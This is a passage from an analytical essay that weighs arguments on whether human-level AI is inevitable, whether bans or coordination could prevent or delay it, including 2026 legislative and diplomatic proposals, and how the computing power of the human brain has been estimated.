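where H(t) is the sum of the hazard up to time *t*. (For a constant 2%, it gives 86% within a century, because it treats the chance as continuous instead of yearly.) Suppose the rate starts at 2% and decays with a time constant of 25 years, meaning that every 25 years it falls to about 37% of its previous value. The hazard then adds up to 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 over all of future time. The probability of arrival can never exceed 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, even though there is some chance of success in every year for ever.

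Arrival is certain in the long run if H(t) grows without limit, but not if it levels off. Bostrom applies the same test to a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. He says the cycle will end "with probability one" unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero fast enough. A rate that falls to zero slowly can still make arrival certain. For example, a rate that starts at 2% and declines as 0.5/(25 + t) halves in the first 25 years and takes another 50 to halve again, but arrival is still certain eventually.

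Something might also end the effort permanently before it succeeds. If arrival has a constant hazard rate *a* and a permanent halt has a constant rate *b*, the probability that arrival comes first is

a / (a + b)

If the chance of arrival in each period is 2% and the chance of a permanent halt is 0.5%, the probability that human-level AI ever arrives is 0.02 / 0.025, or 80%. Allowing more time does not raise this limit, because in the other 20% of cases the effort ends first.

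| Yearly chance of arrival | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 40% | 87% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, declines as 0.5/(25 + t) | 29% | 55% | 84% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, decays with a 25-year time constant | 27% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Constant 2%, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent halt | 37% | 73% | 80% | 80% |

A rate of 0.5% a year for a permanent halt lies between two estimates of extinction risk that Bostrom reports. He thinks survivors of a collapse of civilisation would probably rebuild, so an ordinary disaster would only delay AI, while extinction would end the effort for good. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. Spread evenly, those estimates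 come to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year. If human-level AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it comes before extinction is about 97% on Leslie's figure and 74% on Rees's. Both results may be too low, because some of the danger may come from human-level AI itself, which would have to arrive first.

The claim that human-level AI will eventually arrive is usually conditional on continued progress. A halt in progress wouldn't refute that claim, but it would refute the claim that AI will arrive unconditionally. Harris gets from the first claim to the second by assuming that people will continue making progress because intelligence is valuable. Its value is a good reason to expect people to want to continue, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be able to.

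### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers's conclusion holds only *absent defeaters*. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or motivational, such as active prevention or a lack of will.

He assumes that people will do something if they have the capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. So once people have the capacity to build human-level AI, its arrival follows from the definition of a defeater. The only prediction is that they will acquire this capacity, which he supports mainly with the emulation argument.

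The best-known complaint about Chalmers's exception for defeaters appeared in Rationally Speaking. Pigliucci wrote that when an audience member asked what counted as a defeater, Chalmers said more or less anything that people or nature could put in the way. Pigliucci objected that the argument then amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

In the published paper, Chalmers agrees that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents the predicted outcome, but his definition is narrower. Suppose researchers work for 500 years in peace, with plenty of money and every wish to succeed, and still cannot find the right algorithm or emulate a brain. No defeater would have occurred, so the conclusion would be false. Since it could be proved wrong in this way, the conclusion is not empty.

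Chalmers admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a lack of capacity is blurry, and that limited resources could fall on either side. If engineers in 2300 knew how to build human-level AI but needed ten times the world's electricity to run it, a defender of the claim could call the shortage a defeater and keep the claim, while a critic could say that people never had the capacity. Chalmers thinks the blurriness doesn't matter for his purposes, but anyone who wants to test the claim would have to decide beforehand which shortages count as defeaters.

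The defeaters also make the conclusion weaker than some readers suppose. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) took Chalmers to be arguing for the "inevitability of the singularity", the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Chalmers expects to follow human-level AI. Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. Chalmers replied that they might, and that he was content to conclude only that the singularity will happen if there are no defeaters.

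### Whether "continued progress" assumes the conclusion

The same suspicion applies to the phrase "if technological progress continues". Suppose it means that people keep making progress until they have achieved everything possible. Human-level AI is possible, so they will achieve it. This reasoning is valid but useless, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise just as much. The same argument would prove that people will one day run 100 metres in five seconds, provided that the human body allows it and athletics keeps progressing in this sense.

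Bostrom avoids circularity by making his condition about effort. Laboratories can stay open and scientists can keep publishing whether or not anyone ever builds human-level AI, so his conjecture is a real prediction about what that effort will achieve. But the word "effectively" leaves some room for evasion. If a thousand years of well-funded research produced nothing, a defender might say that the effort had effectively ceased, which would make the argument circular again.

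Harris's "keep going" can mean that people keep trying, or that machines keep getting better at something. Both premises are plausible, but neither guarantees that human-level AI will arrive. It can also mean that machines keep closing the distance to human ability by at least some fixed amount. That premise does guarantee arrival, but it is much harder to defend. His argument seems strong partly because readers can easily accept a weak premise and then draw the conclusion that only the strong one supports.

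One can test whether the claim is circular by asking the person making it to describe a future in which progress continues for 10,000 years and human-level AI never arrives. Someone who can describe one is making a claim about the world, but someone who insists that any such future would not count as progress has made the conclusion part of the definition of progress.

### Why the argument gives no date

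Suppose all these problems are solved, the hazard rate h is constant, and no halt is possible. Human-level AI is then certain to arrive at any rate above zero. The time by which arrival is 50% likely is about 0.69/h, which is 35 years at 2% a year, about 350 years at 0.2%, and about 3,500 years at 0.02%. The claim that human-level AI will come eventually is compatible with all three. Harris's argument has the same limitation, because if its conclusion holds at any speed of progress, we can't use it to infer the speed.

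Harris uses the argument to reject complacency. He calls it a non sequitur to answer a warning about AI by saying that human-level AI is 50 or 100 years away. He is right that its arrival could be certain even if it is that far off, which also means that the argument for certainty doesn't show it will come soon.

People can often be certain that something will happen without knowing when. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five. He also observes that the expected date of the singularity has receded by about a year every year. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected it before 2000, in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Good's missed date is evidence against his estimate of the speed of progress,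 but not against the claim that the singularity will eventually happen.

Chalmers's "within centuries" is a separate premise, based on his judgement of how fast neuroscience and computing would advance. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Predicting a date requires some measure of the speed of progress, which a hardware benchmark is meant to provide.

### When "inevitable" is justified

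It is reasonable to say that human-level AI is inevitable *if progress continues* when these conditions hold:

1. Human-level AI is possible, and people can obtain what they need to build it.
2. "Progress" means something that an observer could recognise without knowing whether human-level AI had arrived.
3. The gains do not approach a limit below human level, or, if one reasons in yearly chances, those chances add up without limit.

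To say that human-level AI is inevitable, and not just inevitable if progress continues, one must also show that nothing will permanently halt the effort first. Nobody can show that, because the risk of human extinction alone is above zero. It may still be justified to say that human-level AI is very likely.

In the example with emulation and machine learning, the probability that human-level AI is possible is 92%. If it is possible, we can assume a 90% chance that the hazard rate stays at 2% a year and a 10% chance that it decays as in the table. The probability of arrival if progress continues is then 0.92 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.39), or about 86%. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent halt lowers the probability of arrival from 100% to 80% if the hazard rate is constant and from 39% to about 35% if it decays, so the total falls to just under 70%.

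A starting rate of 2% a year looks too low given how much intellectual work AI already does. At 10% a year, with everything else unchanged, the total probability rises to about 87%, because human-level AI would probably arrive before a halt or a declining hazard rate could make much difference. The case for eventual arrival now depends much more on how close AI already is than on what people might achieve over thousands of years.

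## Judging whether people could prevent it

The 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent halt in the last example came from estimates of human extinction. People might also stop the work on purpose, which Chalmers calls active prevention and lists among his defeaters. If they could stop it and keep it stopped, human-level AI would be avoidable even while other research continued.

People who argue about whether human-level AI could be prevented often confuse prevention with something weaker. *Prevention* means that nobody ever builds the technology, while *delay* means that somebody builds it later than they otherwise would. People can also take a *different route*, by getting a similar benefit from another technology or leaving the invention to another country. Only prevention would stop human-level AI from eventually arriving, but supporters of a ban may want only a delay.

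### Vinge's argument from competition

People who think prevention is hopeless usually point to competition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He thought each advance in automation gives its owner such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

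This is a good argument against a ban in one country. If only the United States stopped, companies in China and elsewhere would carry on and build the technology, perhaps a few years later. But a ban that covered everyone able to build it would leave no "someone else". To argue that this ban would fail too, Vinge has to claim that governments would cheat on it even though they all had reason to want it. Whether they would depends on how much they feared the technology and how easily they could catch each other cheating. Vinge left some room for choice. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which people can't stop but whose starting conditions they can influence.

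### The determinist case

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They gain if readers believe them, since the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply.

Barnett and colleagues start with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied to patent the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. They also argue that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation,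 street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as Spain did, although the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

Simultaneous invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop him, so the example is poor evidence about what happens when governments try to stop a technology. Lists of inventions are also a biased sample, because they can't include ideas that everyone neglected.

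In *Technocalvinism*, Drago uses the wheel to answer the argument about isolated societies. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and the Incas loaded goods onto the backs of domesticated llamas instead of using carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases count against a fixed order of invention, but they are weak evidence that people can prevent a technology, since the technologies all arrived in the end. The Aztecs did without carts, but the Spanish used them and brought them to Mexico.

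Another reply is that one person can sometimes change history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have ended technological progress for a long time, or permanently. This is a sound objection to the idea that the future is already fixed, but it is little evidence about whether people could give up one technology and keep the rest, because the war would have stopped nearly everything. Petrov could also prevent a launch by himself, whereas thousands of other researchers would continue working on AI if one refused.

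### Technologies without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict some technologies, but claim that restriction fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Countries can limit nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery early in the nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

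They concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but point out that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. AI, by contrast, could raise productivity in almost every industry, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

Drago calls this position unfalsifiable, because one can always say that a technology people gave up can't have been decisive. The charge would be fair if nobody could tell in advance which technologies were decisive. But people could tell in advance that cloning wasn't, because a cloned child takes about 20 years to grow up. By the same test, AI easily counts as decisive, because companies can sell a better model within weeks of finishing it.

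### What people have managed to hold back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, lists valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected more cases, many of them military, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The table sorts some of these cases, plus encryption, by what the restraint achieved.

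| Technology | What people did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccines | The US regulator banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Delay of about 30 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers paused their experiments, then resumed under agreed rules | Short delay |
| Strong encryption | The US government restricted it in the 1990s, then gave up | Short delay at most |
| Nuclear power | Several countries restricted it and burned other fuels | Different route |
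| Nuclear weapons | States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they began or considered | Fewer owners |
| Human cloning | Countries held back, mostly without a joint agreement | Prevention for about a generation |
| Ten-gigaton bombs | The physicist Edward Teller planned them, and nobody built one | Prevention |

Nuclear weapons are the most instructive case, and both sides of the debate cite them. Most governments that considered building a bomb decided against it, which is far more restraint than we would expect if competition alone drove their decisions. But that restraint limited how many countries had a weapon that already existed, while a ban on human-level AI would have to keep anyone from building the first one.

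The clearest cases of people preventing a technology are weaker evidence than they seem. A ten-gigaton bomb would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but militaries had no need for it because smaller bombs could already destroy any city. Cloning is better evidence, because countries with very different cultures reached similar positions without negotiating. However, the related ban on editing the genes of babies has already failed once, in China, where the scientist responsible went to prison.

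Grace's list is therefore much better evidence that people could delay human-level AI than that they could prevent it, and she mostly wants to argue for delay. She argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year. She also criticises the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless. If human-level AI were delayed by 30 years, every forecast that it will arrive in the 2030s would be wrong, but the claim that it will arrive eventually could still be true.

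Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that nobody built get little attention. Some of his examples may have simpler explanations. He attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to the petrol engine's masculine image, but poor batteries would have been enough to cause it. Past restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. Maas was cautious about AI because in 2022 he thought these conditions were absent or weaker for it. The first two are still absent or weaker, since several companies compete and earn billions from intermediate products, but public dislike of AI has grown a great deal.

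### Choosing what comes first

Drago's main proposal is to steer technology, which he thinks people can do by paying for some inventions before others. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still too expensive to compete, and now they rival fossil fuels on cost. He wants the same for AI that helps people do their jobs, along with superhuman tools for narrow fields such as biology, so that fewer people need machines that replace workers entirely. (He too has a commercial interest, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI aligned to individual users.)

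This alternative fits the determinists' own theory surprisingly well. If restriction works only where substitutes exist, anyone who wants to restrict human-level AI should start by creating them. But the substitutes have to stay competitive. When Drago wrote, AI agents were unreliable and tools for human workers were clearly more useful. AI has since become far better at real freelance projects, and each improvement makes it harder to justify the cost of keeping a human in the partnership. Narrow tools may stay competitive longer in fields where they beat general systems, but they would reduce the demand for human-level AI without preventing anyone from building it.

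### When rivals do better by holding back

Vinge assumed that each side gains by building, whatever the other does. Grace tested this with a simple two-player game. A player who builds loses 1 unit. A player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other, but if both build, neither takes anything. This is an arms race because building is always the better choice for each player, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built.

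She then adds a chance *p* that building by anyone causes a catastrophe. Let *C* be what the catastrophe costs each player. If the rival holds back, building is worth

−1 + 10(1 − p) − Cp = 9 − (10 + C)p

and holding back is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − Cp and holding back is worth −Cp − 10(1 − p), so building is better whenever *p* is below 90%.

Grace sets *C* at 10 and *p* at 50%. Building alone then loses 1 unit on average, so a player whose rival holds back should hold back too. If the rival builds, the player loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back, so the player should build. With *C* at 10, each player does best by copying the other for any *p* between 45% and 90%. Below 45% the game is Vinge's race, and above 90% nobody should build.

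Setting *C* at 10 makes human extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%. Grace reports that the typical AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, a range that spans this threshold. So it isn't obvious that the United States and China are in a race that neither can leave. If both thought the risk was 20%, a ban could be in each one's interest as long as it could see the other complying, but a government that thought the risk was 2% would build regardless. Real governments also choose more than once, and can decide how fast to go and how much to spend on safety.

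### How a belief in inevitability feeds the race

The beliefs of governments and companies affect what they do. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat inevitability as a belief about history. They divide those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which considers the transformation certain and includes Vinge and Kurzweil, and a weak camp, which considers it likely and includes Bostrom. According to them, Vinge called the singularity inevitable as early as 1983 but added the desire for competitive advantage to his argument only in 1993.

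Fisher and Severini think the dispute with sceptics depends on three questions science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovations will keep outpacing the obstacles to them. The first looks less open than it did in January 2025, now that machines do so much intellectual work. Choosing a curve to forecast technology often means assuming in advance whether growth will level off. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who criticised Kurzweil's exponential curves, preferred S-shaped ones that level off. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

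They also claim that believing human-level AI is inevitable can make it so. If companies and states are sure that someone will build it, each wants to be first, and their spending brings it closer. Fisher and Severini write that if its arrival ever becomes inevitable, the main cause will be that enough powerful competitors thought it was. This is plausible but slightly overstated, because a race needs only the weaker belief that a rival *might* succeed. Believing in inevitability also gives competitors a reason not to negotiate. Barnett and colleagues reason this way when they conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. In the game above, a player who is certain that the other will build should build too, even when the risk is high enough that both would prefer a ban.

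### How long a ban could last

Suppose that governments agree on a worldwide ban, and that in any year it has a 1% chance of collapsing. The probability that it lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It has an even chance of lasting 69 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand, so it would delay human-level AI for a long time rather than prevent it.

A ban can last forever only if its yearly chance of collapse keeps falling fast enough. The same arithmetic applies to the hazard rate of AI's arrival.

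| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 28% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Constant 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, declines as 1/(100 + t) | 80% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, decays with a 25-year time constant | 85% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The risk may fall over time if people get better at coordinating. Critics of determinism have argued that humanity coordinates poorly today but is slowly becoming more able to choose its direction, partly because of new technology for reaching and checking agreements. If they are right, a ban that survived its first few decades might become very secure. History only partly supports this hope, since the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons have lasted for decades but several states have acquired the bomb anyway.

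The risk may also rise over time, because as computing power gets cheaper and methods improve, more groups would be able to break the ban unless it also covered chips and research. If five countries each had an independent 1% chance per year of breaking the ban, the probability that it lasts a century would fall from 37% to under 1%. Real countries watch and copy one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but a ban that depends on many parties is still more fragile than the 1% example suggests.

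### Proposals in 2026

The most ambitious current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

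Whether the Act would ban human-level AI depends on its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill's summary, as reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would cover human-level AI and perhaps some models already on sale. The sponsors evidently expect Vinge's objection, because the Act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere.

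Congress has not passed the bill. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that Sanders will then have a Senate majority behind him. That majority might not support a ban, and President Trump, who opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, could veto one.

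The talks between the United States and China are more modest. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise limits how armies use AI but not how capable AI becomes. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

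Companies and voters have also acted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. In November's elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Anthropic's delay is short, and competitors may use it to catch up. The data-centre votes will mostly move construction elsewhere, unless so many places adopt similar rules that builders run out of sites. Human cloning shows that local decisions can add up in this way, but no one gave up large profits by not cloning people.

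A 10% chance that an enforceable worldwide ban begins before human-level AI exists would only slightly lower the 87% chance of eventual arrival from the earlier example, mainly because the ban is unlikely to begin. If the ban has a constant 1% yearly chance of collapse and humanity has a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent halt, the ban collapses first in 0.01/0.015, or 67%, of cases. The chance of eventual arrival is then 0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 0.67 × 87%, or about 84%. If the ban's risk of collapse instead decays with a 25-year time constant, the chance of eventual arrival is about 80%. If Chan is right about a treaty, even a 10% chance of a ban is too high.

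## Estimating the computing power of the brain

Hardware-based timelines need a benchmark, and forecasters usually choose the computing power needed to run a machine that could do what a human brain does. The brain has no instruction set or clock speed from which to calculate this figure, so forecasters have inferred it from the eye, the number of connections between brain cells, the energy the brain uses and the computation needed to simulate it. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the methods for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and found no consensus among neuroscientists or anyone else.

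### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot builders had written programs that did similar work. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals a difference in light across one patch of the image or over time. That amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
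2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Grace (2015) converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a formula that fits the measured speeds of computers. The difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

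The last step is the easiest to dispute. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar has given dimensions that make it several times bigger, about 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, which would cut the estimate to 4 × 10¹². In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) made a similar calculation using numbers of cells instead of volumes and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Moravec objected that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them understates how much more the brain can do. Scaling by the number of connections between neurons would raise his figure to as much as 10¹⁵.

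Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye darts from one point to another. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the exact signals that leave a retina. These networks use 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each fibre, where Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions a second. Scaling their requirements up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and because predicting every signal may be harder than doing the retina's job.

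Moravec's total comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec tested his result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so he took the closeness of their chess match as support for the estimate.

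This proves very little. Moravec got the one-thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his own estimate of the brain's, and nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency in any other way. An estimate of 10¹⁷ instructions a second would have given about 1/33,000, and he could have argued just as easily that the brain is very inefficient at chess because it evolved to find food and deal with other people. The result also depends on Deep Blue's program. Phones now run chess programs that beat any human while examining far fewer positions a second than Deep Blue did. The match does show that 3 million MIPS, with the right program, was enough to equal the best human at one intellectual task.

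### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass from one cell to the next at junctions called synapses. The most common method of estimating the brain's computing power multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each synapse receives per second, and then by the number of calculations each spike counts as.

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second for each connection. In 2005 he settled on 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to reproduce the brain's functions, and allowed up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular personality.

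Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits of information per signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and treated each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. Someone who understood the signal could compute it once instead of thousands of times.

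Kurzweil and Bostrom both assumed firing rates that now look far too high. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, largely because spikes use energy. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Bostrom's estimate would have been 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second if he had assumed one spike a second and kept his other numbers the same.

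Carlsmith's own estimate starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which together receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. His low figure is one FLOP per spike, because a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can represent as a single addition. His high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, to allow for more complicated behaviour at the synapse and for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

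A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. Simple models of a neuron need about 100 FLOP/s and a standard detailed one needs about a million, so simulating 100 billion neurons again takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain has other ways of signalling, including hormones and other chemicals that spread between cells, and glia, the cells that support neurons. Carlsmith doubts these would add much, since most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

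Two of his choices could make the range too low. First, he counts calculations only when a spike arrives, while a program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Second, he uses standard neuron models, and individual neurons may do more than these models include. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron, and it needed about 10⁷ FLOP for each millisecond simulated. This equals 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron and 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, although a smaller network might have done nearly as well.

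### Using the brain's energy supply

Merkle avoided counting synapses by asking how many nerve impulses the brain could afford. It uses about 25 watts, of which he assigned 10 to computation. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of the cell's membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. Merkle treated that stretch as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, with a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts. The energy of one jump is

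½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

Ten watts is ten joules a second, which pays for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. People recognise a picture in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse. In 100 milliseconds, a signal can therefore cross at most 100 synapses, and it travels about 100 millimetres. He concluded that a signal crosses roughly one synapse per millimetre, which makes a jump equivalent to a synapse operation. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a typical neuron connects to thousands of others through branches, and one reaction time is little evidence of how closely synapses are spaced. Using this result and estimates from synapses and the retina, Merkle put the brain's raw power between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second.

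Physics sets a much higher limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so a conventional computer running on the same power could perform at most about 10²¹ such operations a second.

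The limit applies to the brain only if its operations resemble those of a computer. In theory, a machine can compute while erasing almost no information if it keeps enough to reverse each step. Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the brain almost certainly doesn't work this way. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

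### Simulating the brain in increasing detail

In 2008 the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. A model that represents only the average activity of groups of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one that tracks individual spikes would need 10¹⁸. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of every cell would raise this to 10²², and adding the concentrations of the chemicals inside would raise it to 10²⁵. The most detailed model, which simulates the random motion of single molecules, would need 10⁴³.

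Most people at a workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level of detail was between tracking spikes and tracking chemicals, a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. But the poll was informal, and the attendees were probably not typical of neuroscientists. The estimates are also very rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure of 10¹⁸ doesn't appear to fit the method Sandberg and Bostrom used for the other levels.

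### Comparing communication

The research group AI Impacts reasoned that moving information may limit a brain or a computer more than arithmetic does. Engineers measure how fast a computer moves information in traversed edges per second, the rate at which it can follow the links in a large network. In the brain, the equivalent of following a link is a spike crossing a synapse. The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ crossings a second.

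In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion traversed edges per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its communication corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That assumption is weak because the ratio in computers results from engineers' design choices, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have produced the same one. The brain stores memory at the synapses, where it also computes, and may devote far more of its resources to communication than a supercomputer does.

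### Carlsmith's central figure

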